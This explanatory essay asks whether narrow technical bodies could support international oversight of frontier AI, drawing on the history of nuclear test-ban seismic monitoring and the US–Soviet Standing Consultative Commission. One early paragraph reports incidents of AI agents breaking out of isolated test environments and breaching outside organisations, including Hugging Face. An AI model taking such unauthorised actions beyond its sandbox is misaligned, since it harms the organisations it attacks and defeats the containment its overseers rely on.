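# Can narrow technical bodies support international oversight of frontier AI?

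## What a narrow technical body is and why it is proposed for frontier AI

A narrow technical body is a standing international organisation, staffed or advised by specialists, with one limited job set out in writing and no general power to make policy. Examples include the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, and the organisation that runs the monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban. Researchers and some governments have wanted something similar for artificial intelligence for years. In 2018 France and Canada planned an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate panel, and the literature review *International AI Institutions* later listed forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions, many of them far broader than a technical body.

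The more recent proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. Which models count changes over time, and there is no agreed test. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, note that people sometimes use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. It is measurable, and larger systems are generally more powerful, but the link could weaken as algorithms get more efficient, so a treaty that sets a fixed compute threshold may become outdated. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, add that last year's frontier models are already outdated and widely available, which means that any body responsible for frontier AI has to keep deciding which systems to cover.

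Oversight means checking what developers and states do with frontier AI, with some consequence when they fail a check. An institute that only tests a model and publishes the score is not yet overseeing anyone.

A body's mandate is the text that sets out what it may do, on what subjects and for whom. Its scope is what it does in practice. The two can differ when staff take on work that isn't in the text, or when members withhold resources from a task that the text plainly allows. Some bodies also become anchors, meaning that other rules and decisions depend on their findings or procedures. Ho and colleagues give the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. States close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack its certification, so its technical findings affect which flights can enter which countries.

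Under a consensus rule, any member can block a decision by objecting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes its key documents by consensus. Government representatives and scientists go through them line by line, though every amendment has to agree with the underlying scientific report.

### Who checks frontier AI in late 2026

National governments do most of the oversight of frontier AI, largely by agreement with the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test the major laboratories' frontier models before release under voluntary agreements, as Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, wrote in a July 2026 opinion piece. He identified no multilateral body whose technical staff can examine a laboratory's work, and no shared system for reporting incidents across borders.

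Washington can also use export controls, which are a blunter tool. According to Accascina, an export-control suspension took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later the Commerce Department cleared it for roughly a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions, and European officials publicly complained about depending on them.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine providers that break the rules. The newest American arrangement is a White House accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed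 accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Demand for firmer oversight rose after AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, entered outside computer systems without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, according to the evaluation group METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). By September, OpenAI itself wanted mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

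### The jobs a technical body can hold

Six jobs come up repeatedly in the proposals and in the older bodies they draw on. They run roughly from advice to inspection:

| Job | Familiar example | What the body needs from others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing the science | IPCC | Experts' time and published research |
| Setting standards | Codex Alimentarius Commission | Members who will draft together; the standards themselves are not enforceable |
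| Receiving reports | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under its 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | Early notice of an accident |
| Settling disputes about compliance | World Trade Organization | Evidence, argument and acceptance of a ruling |
| Testing | UK AI Security Institute (a national body) | Access to the product |
| Verifying | IAEA safeguards | Accounts of nuclear material, and inspectors on site |

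Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection measures the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency has two rows because one organisation can do several jobs, and a state that welcomes accident warnings may still object to inspectors.

The ordering is loose in places. A trade panel needs no inspectors, yet its ruling can cost the losing side far more than a scientific report would. The IPCC is at the mild end because it doesn't tell governments what to do, but it is a large undertaking. Ho and colleagues cite an assessment in which 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers.

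Ho and colleagues rank types of monitoring by how intrusive they are. Self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, is the least intrusive. In the middle are organisations that check whether a country has adopted good regulations and sometimes whether it enforces them, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. IAEA-style inspection is the most intrusive, and its rough counterpart for AI would be detecting and inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive.

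Testing is the only row in the table without a familiar international example, and it may be hard to do well. Evaluators mostly prompt a model to draw out particular abilities and behaviours. Hausenloy and Dennis point out that this cannot prove a model safe, since some capabilities appear only after release. A testing body could usefully report what it found, but it would have much more trouble showing that it had found everything.

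### Where the hope of growth comes from

A small body is appealing partly because it might grow or lead governments to accept political agreements they would have refused at the start. This idea has a history in political science.

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in London, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, when many of his contemporaries wanted a federation of states to replace the failed League of Nations. In *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, Rosenboim (2013) explains that Mitrany thought legal pacts had failed because states cared less about enforcing them than about their immediate interests, and that a federation would reproduce the defects of the state on a larger scale. But he saw that people in different countries share practical needs that no single state can meet, such as transport and currency exchange. Under his approach, called functionalism,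 each need would give rise to its own agency, whose authority would come from its function and be limited to it. He expected governments to accept these agencies more readily than a federal union because they would be flexible and easy to set up. States would survive, but the agencies would take over some of their responsibilities.

Frontier AI fits Mitrany's approach awkwardly. He wanted institutions to arise from practical needs rather than from goals such as peace and security. Shared methods for testing models seem to be such a need, but much of the pressure for oversight comes from fear of weapons and cyberattacks, which are security concerns.

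Critics have also objected to Mitrany's trust in experts. He assumed that technocrats' policies would be "technically self-determined" and that nobody would contest them. Several critics find this antidemocratic and naive, according to *International functionalism and democracy*, though that article considers the assumption inessential to functionalism. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international*, a French rereading of Mitrany, says more bluntly that his argument ends up suggesting that experts can resolve political conflicts by debating them.

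Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave politics a much larger role. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community and argued that states which integrate one sector of their economies come under pressure to integrate others, because the original project works better if they do. He called this spillover, though Niemann and Schmitter (2009) complain that writers have since used the term for different phenomena. For a technical body, it helps to distinguish growth in its own task from the spread of cooperation to political questions elsewhere, because a body can grow for decades without any political agreement following.

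In Ernst Haas's account, spillover depends on people pushing for it. John Ruggie, Peter Haas, Philippe Schmitter and Antje Wiener (2008) describe the steps in their introduction to a reissue of his 1964 book, *Beyond the nation state*. Leaders adopt a new goal, and the project then mobilises political elites, including those who deal with neighbouring subjects. The organisation's secretariat promotes the idea, monitors members' performance and develops further commitments. Together with outside groups, it also draws on unexpected supporters. Haas thought that outside shocks, changes of leadership or a burst of nationalism could derail the process.

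Haas's own test case, in his 1964 book, was the International Labour Organization, where unions and employers sit alongside governments. It had built up a meaningful body of labour law, but Haas concluded that it could not rise above the politics of its members' governments. Labour, management and governments wanted different things, which left its leadership little room to act. Consensus settled on what the political scientist Robert Cox, quoted by Ruggie and his co-authors, called the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services".

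Stanley Hoffmann, who argued with Haas for years, thought the success of such cooperation in the "low politics" of economic and social coordination would have little or no effect on the "high politics" of sovereignty, which states guard most closely. Haas replied that the line between them was not so clear and that Europe would get past it. This disagreement is probably central for AI, because the same test result can be ordinary product information to a regulator and military intelligence to a rival state. Which of these a government sees will depend on the capability being tested.

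### Starting narrow, for and against

The practical case for starting small rests mainly on what states will agree to now, so it holds even if Haas is wrong about growth. *International AI Institutions* reports von Ingersleben's finding that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on AI standards in transnational standards organisations, while governments are much less willing to collaborate on ethical standards for AI. This is encouraging only up to a point, because drafting a standard together exposes very little and doesn't show whether either country would give the other's experts access to an unreleased model.

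A limited job also avoids some of the fears that cause bigger agreements to fail. Ho and colleagues expect states to worry that others will cheat in secret and that inspectors will carry state secrets home to adversaries. A body that compares test methods or passes on reports gives states less reason for either fear. Its experts come to share methods, so when two governments disagree about a model, they at least know they measured the same thing. *International AI Institutions* also describes how measures that let states see more of what others are doing can build confidence in mutual compliance, and so support stricter institutions.

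AI companies might accept an international evaluation out of self-interest. Accascina thinks it would give laboratories a credential they could use in markets beyond Britain and America, and would spare them separate national deals. He is arguing for a UN role, however, and laboratories may not see their interests as he does.

A narrow body may, however, keep to the easy issues. Organisations with wide membership tend to be slow, and they may agree only on the minimum that every member will accept. *International AI Institutions* reports the further criticism that they can appear to hold a common position without any power to enforce it. A government under pressure to act could then point to the body, fund it modestly and do nothing else.

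A narrow technical body would still face political questions. Ruggie and his colleagues observe that many scholars have given up Haas's distinction between the technical and the political, because technical decisions have political consequences. For example, choosing which dangerous capabilities to test for is a technical decision that also determines whose products look dangerous.

A narrow body may also gain powers too slowly. The IAEA began in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997. *International AI Institutions* cites critics who doubt that AI allows time for such a gradual approach. They may well be right, but the objection also applies to ambitious designs, since a powerful inspectorate would presumably take longer to negotiate than a small office.

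Some people who want international action do not think an international body should do technical work. Hausenloy and Dennis argue that a UN institution should build norms and consensus and leave technical regulation alone, because a few private companies, mostly American, hold the safety expertise and computing power. Accascina argues nearly the opposite, that the UN has produced plenty of principles but has nobody who can examine a model, so it should start with a small standing evaluation unit. They disagree partly because Hausenloy and Dennis wrote in 2023, when governments had barely begun to build their own testing institutes. The concentration of expertise in companies is a harder problem, which a new UN office would not solve.

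Frontier AI development is also concentrated in two countries, the United States and China, and neither seems very willing to open its laboratories to a multilateral body. Accascina compares this with 1953, when Washington and Moscow dominated nuclear technology and an international agency looked politically impossible. The IAEA began work four years later. The comparison gives some hope, but it also implies that a deal between the two powers, made outside a multilateral body or before one exists, could determine what that body can do.

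The older bodies are the best evidence available on most of these disputes. Three questions apply to each body: what it was allowed to do, how that changed, and how deals made by the strongest powers affected it.

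## The Group of Scientific Experts and the nuclear test ban

In 1958 governments first asked an international group of scientists how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Underground testing was the difficult part. On 19 September 1957 the United States had set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada and the first underground test to trap all of its radioactive products. Foreign governments could not collect fallout from a test like that, so they would have to rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

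The US Atomic Energy Commission at first announced that instruments had detected the Rainier explosion no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists objected, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist who worked on test monitoring in Geneva from the 1970s, adds in *The GSE Story* (2025) that the Alaskan recording contained numerous signals of about the same size within a single day, so the explosion was harder to pick out than the new figure suggested.

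The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958, after intense negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The delegates generally agreed that sound, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal an explosion on the surface or in the atmosphere, and that sound waves in the water would reveal one in the ocean. They also agreed that seismic waves were the only means of detecting a deep underground test.

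The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. The posts would detect and identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, but only a small share of those matching one kiloton. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining tenth of the larger events. Although the scientists largely agreed on the physics, the Soviet side expected 20 such events a year and the American side 100.

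American underground tests that autumn upset the agreement because they suggested that an explosion of a given size shook the ground less than the experts had assumed, so more earthquakes would resemble explosions. American scientists also worked out that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay that draws on this history for AI monitoring, Daley (2026) explains that the effect was real but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of a ban picked the assumptions most favourable to a cheating country, while supporters stressed how hard hiding a test this way would be and what would happen to a country that got caught.

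### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the number of on-site inspections allowed each year had come to represent the disagreement between the American and Soviet governments. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three, and the United States was asking for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

Daley treats each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from seismology. Three inspections would have covered roughly 3 to 15 per cent of the 20 to 100 doubtful events a year estimated in 1958, and seven would have covered 7 to 35 per cent. These shares are rough because the estimates assumed a network that nobody had built. Inspections on that scale could deter cheating only by creating some chance of discovery, and seismologists could not say how large a chance was enough. That depended on how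 much each government wanted the ban, how far it trusted the other, and what it thought foreign inspectors might see on their way to the site.

The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban. The treaty that the two powers and Britain signed later in 1963 did not cover underground tests, the one category that required intrusive verification. It therefore needed no inspectors, and underground testing continued.

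### A standing group that could not negotiate

In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a study by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers, on detecting underground nuclear tests. They judged explosions of ten kilotons or more easy to detect anywhere, and those of one to ten kilotons detectable in most regions. Explosions below one kiloton were difficult to detect, especially if the tester muffled them. The seismologists thought 50 to 100 high-quality stations could be enough.

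Experts also met occasionally at the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva, now called the Conference on Disarmament. After a meeting there in July 1973, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would not lead to anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from political authorities and a consistent agenda. Sweden brought the idea to the conference in March 1976, and on 22 July the conference set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. The group's job, as stated in its full title, was to consider how countries could work together to detect and identify seismic events.

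Its mandate, as Console sets it out, was to specify the characteristics of a monitoring system with these parts:

- a global network of seismic stations, selected from existing and planned ones
- transmission facilities for the timely exchange of data between stations and data centres
- the facilities, procedures and costs involved in detecting, locating and identifying seismic events at those centres, and in distributing the results

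The group's task was to produce a design, and it had no authority to negotiate a treaty. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a brief by the London verification organisation VERTIC, says this is normal for expert groups of this kind. The task also excluded on-site inspections, every detection method other than seismology, and deciding how much certainty a ban required, the question that had divided the governments in 1963.

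Experts and officials from 21 member states of the conference and six invited countries, including Norway and Australia, took part in at least one of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union and most of its allies missed the first session in August 1976 but had joined by the following summer. A Chinese expert was attending by 1986. The first chairman, Ulf Ericsson of Sweden, died in 1982, and the group unanimously elected Dahlman to succeed him.

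The group worked by consensus, like the conference above it. Any member could keep a finding out of a report, and the conference had to approve each new session, so governments had repeated chances to stop the work, but none did. The conference gave the group a new mandate in August 1979, and the group was still meeting under it twelve years later.

VERTIC offers a plausible reason for this. There was little or no political interest in a test ban when the group started, and its research was not connected to political negotiations. A delegation could agree on the format of a seismic bulletin without conceding anything about a treaty. Dahlman concluded that scientists can do preparatory work before governments commit to negotiating. He also thought the formal link to the conference mattered because it allowed states to invest in stations and experiments as well as send people to meetings. As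 a former chairman, he is not a neutral witness, but governments did spend money on stations and experiments over two decades.

### The three technical tests

The group's early work was modest. Under the scheme it adopted in 1978, analysts at each station read the day's seismograms by eye and noted when each signal arrived and how strong it was. National centres then sent these summaries, called Level I data, by telex over the World Meteorological Organization's system for carrying weather data. Level II data were mainly the recorded waveforms, which were many orders of magnitude larger. Countries would supply them only on request, for events of particular interest. A data centre that received only the summaries had to trust each station's reading of its own instruments.

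The first large test, GSETT-1, took place in 1984 and used Level I data, sent mostly over the meteorological system. Experimental data centres combined the national reports into lists of events. The test showed that Cold War rivals could run a common reporting routine, but the exchange of waveforms remained largely untested. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data as well, and in 1987 the group agreed to a second test that would include it.

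GSETT-2 ran at full scale from 22 April to 9 June 1991. It covered 42 consecutive days of data from 60 stations in 34 countries, and four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, processed the results. The group's own report, published by the Conference on Disarmament (1991), describes an experiment that mostly worked and had a good many faults:

- About a fifth of the 65,000 reported signals reached the centres after the deadline.
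- The centres could not match more than half of the signals to any event, partly because national centres were reporting many small local ones.
- Final bulletins were generally one or two days behind a seven-day schedule, and a few were at least fifteen days late.
- All four centres reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins.

The uneven distribution of stations made this worse. About half were in or around Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, while coverage of Africa and South America was sparse. Waveforms did considerably improve the event lists, especially the depth estimates. Depth helps distinguish earthquakes from explosions because many earthquakes happen far deeper than any country could drill.

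The group also acknowledged that it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a seismic signal, which it called crucially important for states monitoring a test ban. The word "identify" had been in the group's title for fifteen years. By 1991 the group could tell governments where and when a seismic event had occurred, but it had no common method for determining whether the event was a nuclear explosion.

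GSETT-3 replaced the four centres with a single prototype in Arlington, Virginia, so there were no longer four lists to reconcile. The prototype operated continuously from January 1995 to February 2000. The planned network had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and more than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff. The prototype eventually took in data from more than 200 facilities, including instruments that detected sound in the oceans and sampled the air for radioactive material. Its reviewed bulletins contained 99,212 events, or more than fifty a day. Console calls GSETT-3 a success. He took part in the work, but he can point to two established earthquake agencies that used its bulletins to improve their own.

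### From prototype to treaty

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating a comprehensive ban in 1994. Under their mandate, the negotiators had to take the group's work into account, according to the Conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1995). This formally brought the group's work into the political negotiations, but the negotiators did not simply adopt it. At the end of November 1994 the United States, Russia, Canada and Australia each submitted proposals for a monitoring system, and a separate expert group under the negotiating committee discussed the technical choices in February and March 1995.

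Seismic stations cannot sample fallout, so the negotiators in that second group added stations for radioactive particles and gases, underwater sound, and infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear. China also proposed satellites and a network for detecting electromagnetic pulses, but the final system includes neither. GSETT-3 gave the negotiators a working version of the seismic part to watch while they argued about the text.

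The three parts of the 1976 mandate all have direct counterparts in the treaty of 1996:

| What the group had to specify in 1976 | What the treaty's system contains |
| --- | --- |
| A global network of seismic stations | The International Monitoring System, with 321 stations using four technologies, and 16 laboratories |
| Transmission facilities | A closed global communications network |
| Data centres and their procedures | One International Data Centre |
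| Nothing | Consultation between states, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections |

The group held its last meeting in August 1996, and the treaty opened for signature the next month. On 19 November the signatories created a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to build the system. The Arlington prototype kept running until the Vienna centre could take over, and its software moved to Vienna in a series of releases that ended in early 2002. Many of the group's members also joined the commission, as staff or as national delegates.

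### Thirty years of preparation

The treaty is still not in force because all 44 states named in it must ratify it first. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine of them are holding it up. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga, which is not one of the 44, brought the number of parties to 179 when it ratified the treaty in the summer of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

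The Preparatory Commission, usually called the CTBTO after the organisation it is preparing, has kept going because the signatories defined preparation to include provisionally operating the monitoring stations and data centre. The commission must ensure that the verification system can do its job on the day the treaty takes effect, and no one can know whether the system works until it has run. The commission has therefore been able to monitor the world for decades without exceeding its mandate. All signatories are members and owe dues, whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

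CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that by the middle of 2025 the commission had installed 301 of the 321 stations and certified 292. It employed 340 people from 92 countries on an annual budget of about $139 million, and had received the equivalent of about $3.1 billion since 1997. About 2,000 authorised users in 153 states could see its data. In 2024, the certified primary seismic stations delivered 88 per cent of the expected data, and the underwater-sound stations 85 per cent.

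North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 provide the best evidence of how well the monitoring system performs. For the first, of about magnitude 4.1, the data centre used detections from 22 seismic stations and narrowed the location to an area of 880 square kilometres. For the sixth, on 3 September 2017, it used detections from 189 stations and narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres. The commission had certified more stations by then, but the explosion was also much larger, at magnitude 6.1, so the larger network does not explain all of the improvement. In each case signatories received data in near real time.

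This is a good record. But North Korea announced every one of these tests, so nobody had to use the network's data to prove that a government had carried out a test it denied. An explosion that a state wanted to hide would probably be much smaller, and other governments would argue over what the signals meant.

The treaty allows for an on-site inspection in that situation, but states can request one only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, the commission has no right to send anyone to the site of a suspected test, though it has prepared to do so. It has equipment, a draft manual and a roster of about 240 surrogate inspectors, and it held full field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Sri Lanka agreed to host a third but withdrew in February 2025, and the commission then turned to Namibia for an exercise in 2026.

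### Money and renewed testing in 2026

The commission depends on dues from states that have not ratified the treaty. In 2007 the United States, which was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget, lost its voting rights because it owed $38 million (The Washington Times, 2007). Officials in Vienna feared that other countries would withhold money too.

Payment is again a problem. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists Russia, but not the United States, among the states that had paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of that year. By 21 June 2026, China had paid only part of its dues for the year, and neither the United States nor Russia had paid in full. However, the US government has continued to support CTBTO by donating software that the data centre is using to rebuild its seismic processing. The centre received the latest version of one component in January 2025.

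The budget is also on zero nominal growth, so it stays the same in cash while prices rise. The European Union has expressed concern about this, and in August 2026 it urged countries in arrears to pay without further delay, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*. A statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, recommends that the secretariat work out how to adjust its plans for 2026 to 2029 if the money does not grow. A frozen budget is particularly difficult for this body because it has to repair and replace ageing stations worldwide just to maintain its current coverage.

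The larger threat is that testing may resume. The US State Department has voiced concern about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019. In late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Both countries deny it, and Russia says it would test only if the United States tested first. The commission's head, Robert Floyd, has warned that one test would start a spiral, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). He has lobbied in Moscow and met State Department officials, but he has no authority to give states orders.

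Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very low-yield nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) concedes that the available data from the commission's network and other civilian seismic networks are inconclusive. The concession is more believable because the association campaigns for the treaty and has every reason to present the network as decisive. The association also says that the system may be unable to tell with confidence whether a very small event was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake.

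Floyd sounds more confident, saying that any state developing a nuclear weapon would need to test it and that the test "will be known to all". The two statements are compatible. Floyd is talking about a state that needs a sizeable explosion to find out whether its first weapon works, while Washington is accusing a country that has had nuclear weapons for decades and might learn something from a very small explosion. The network is much better at detecting the first kind of test.

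The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to discuss voluntary measures at their former test sites to show they are complying. Campaigners proposed much the same thing in 2005, and some states called it premature.

### What the group's narrowness achieved

The clearest benefit of the group's work was that it saved time. When governments decided to negotiate in 1994, they already had a tested design for the seismic network and specialists from both sides of the Cold War who had worked together for years. They finished the treaty in under three years, which they probably could not have done if they had also had to settle data formats and station types from scratch.

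VERTIC goes further and credits the group with helping to keep the idea of a test ban alive. The evidence for this is thin, though it may be right. VERTIC was exploring a similar group for nuclear disarmament when it wrote this, and much of the history comes from people who took part. The end of the Cold War is enough to explain why negotiations began when they did. The group's influence is much clearer in what the negotiators built than in their decision to start.

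The group's work also grew a great deal without bringing about political agreement, which supports Stanley Hoffmann's side of his argument with Ernst Haas. Telex bulletins became a global system that costs more than 100 million dollars a year, but only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty have done so, and the holdouts include the two strongest powers. The network has even become part of at least one holdout's case for waiting. Israel says that a robust verification system in the Middle East is one of its main considerations before it ratifies, and complains that some stations in the region are unbuilt or supply no data, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Israel also ties its decision to the overall regional situation, so finishing the stations would probably not be enough.

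Better seismology could not end the argument of 1963. In 1958 the experts were unsure about one event in ten at five kilotons. The 1969 study put the difficult range below one kiloton, and the Lop Nur allegation concerns a very low-yield explosion. Each improvement has moved the dispute to smaller tests, which matter less militarily. But some doubt remains at every level, and governments still have to decide how much to accept. In 1963 Moscow and Washington were at least negotiating how many inspections to allow, whereas no inspection is available for the event at Lop Nur.

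## The Standing Consultative Commission in US–Soviet arms control

The Standing Consultative Commission was a private forum where American and Soviet officials discussed whether their countries were keeping their nuclear arms agreements. The two governments provided for it in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty limited each country's defences against long-range nuclear missiles to two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Neither country could defend its whole territory, so each would remain exposed to retaliation if it attacked first.

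The commission worked under a treaty already in force, unlike the seismologists in Geneva, who spent twenty years designing a monitoring system for a treaty that did not exist. It had no instruments of its own. Each country watched the other with satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaty called national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide weapons from them. Either side could use the commission to ask the other about something it had seen.

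### Two delegations and no staff of its own

Article XIII of the treaty set out the commission's mandate. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a declassified hearing with two American commissioners, reproduces the list. The two governments were to use the commission to:

- consider questions about compliance, and related situations that might be ambiguous
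- volunteer information that would give the other side confidence
- consider unintended interference with national technical means
- agree on procedures and dates for dismantling surplus weapons
- consider changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty
- consider amendments to the treaty and further limits on strategic arms

This mandate would have allowed the commission to negotiate new arms limits, but the governments did that in separate talks, according to *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, a book from about 1990 that defends the treaty. The commission also oversaw the 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive missiles and a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. SALT II, the offensive arms treaty of 1979, would have added a running count of each side's weapons to its duties, but the treaty never came into force.

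A memorandum of December 1972 formally established the commission. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it wanted. The first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had worked on foreign missiles at the CIA for fourteen years, and his Soviet counterpart was a general. Under the *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* (copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists), the commissioners took turns presiding and each side paid its own expenses. The commission had no neutral chair or joint secretariat, so nobody could make a finding that either government opposed.

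The delegations had to meet at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. They met in Geneva, often for five or six weeks, according to the session dates in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). By September 1979 they were in their sixteenth session.

The commission could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Graybeal told the senators that this rule gave neither commissioner a veto over his own government, and that Washington could release the results if it decided this served American interests. The executive branch also told several congressional committees about any specific understandings the commission reached.

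### How a complaint was raised and settled

The delegations began with work that did not require either side to accuse the other of violations. By June 1974 they had agreed how each side would dismantle or replace surplus launchers and ABM components, and how it would notify the other. The two governments signed these procedures in Moscow on 3 July.

Complaints began early in 1975, when the United States asked for a special session. US intelligence agencies reported what they had seen, a committee of senior officials recommended whether to raise it, and the president decided. An intelligence officer travelled with the delegation to advise on what it could say without revealing how the United States knew. The commissioner usually warned his counterpart in advance, and the two could exchange messages between sessions. A case generally ended when the activity stopped, when an explanation satisfied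 the side that had complained, or when the delegations wrote a more precise rule.

Graybeal listed eight American complaints and five Soviet ones. He thought the only legitimate Soviet complaint was about shelters the Americans had put over missile silos. Another Soviet complaint was about the privacy of the commission's proceedings.

In one case, the United States complained about what looked like new missile silos, which the Interim Agreement prohibited. The Soviet delegation said they were command centres. Eventually the Soviet side laid out pieces of the new facilities where American satellites could see them, and the United States dropped the matter without needing to send inspectors into the country.

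The radar case took longer. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", because a country could otherwise upgrade its defences against aircraft until they could stop missiles. The negotiators had not agreed what the phrase meant. During 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system operating at the Sary Shagan test range during ABM tests. The radar might have been there for range safety or to take measurements, and the United States considered both uses acceptable. The United States raised the matter in the commission, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

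In 1978 the delegations agreed on when a radar counted as tested in an ABM mode. It did if, for example, it guided an ABM interceptor, or if it tracked a strategic missile while working with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. Tracking a missile was not enough by itself. The two sides also agreed not to test air-defence and ABM components simultaneously at the same range. When the Soviet Union later used air-defence radars at Sary Shagan in somewhat different ways, the delegations wrote a further understanding in 1985. It reportedly required a detailed explanation whenever a side used the exception for air safety or defence of the range.

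This is a good result, though the halt doesn't show what the Soviet crews had been doing. They may have collected the data they wanted before the United States complained. The definition did more lasting good. In 1990 the US government acknowledged that it knew of no violations of the definition, though it still claimed that the Soviet Union had probably violated a 1972 American interpretation that Moscow had never accepted.

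The commission was much less useful when the governments had not agreed on a rule. The United States had relied partly on a unilateral statement to distinguish "light" missiles from "heavy" ones, and then the Soviet Union deployed the large SS-19. A senator asked Graybeal whether this violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". Graybeal thought unilateral statements did not bind the Soviet Union, so the commission had nothing to enforce.

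### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American intelligence detected a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward. This one was about 740 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. Such radars take years to build, and one in the interior could help direct a nationwide missile defence.

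General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet reply was that it would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. American officials pointed out that it looked like other Soviet early-warning radars and filled a gap in their coverage. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* traces how the Soviet position then changed:

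| Date | Soviet position |
| --- | --- |
| October 1985 | Construction will stop if the United States gives up early-warning radars in Greenland and England |
| October 1987 | Construction stops without conditions |
| July 1988 | The equipment will go if Washington accepts the traditional reading of the treaty |
| September 1988 | An international space organisation can take over the site |
| September 1989 | The whole radar will go, without conditions |

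A US congressional team visited the site in September 1987 and found a poorly built shell with ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blast. The radar's planned frequency also suited early warning much better than guiding interceptors. Soviet planners most likely put an early-warning radar inland because building one or two in remote northeastern Siberia would have cost far more. The radar was therefore less dangerous than Washington had feared, but it was still a violation.

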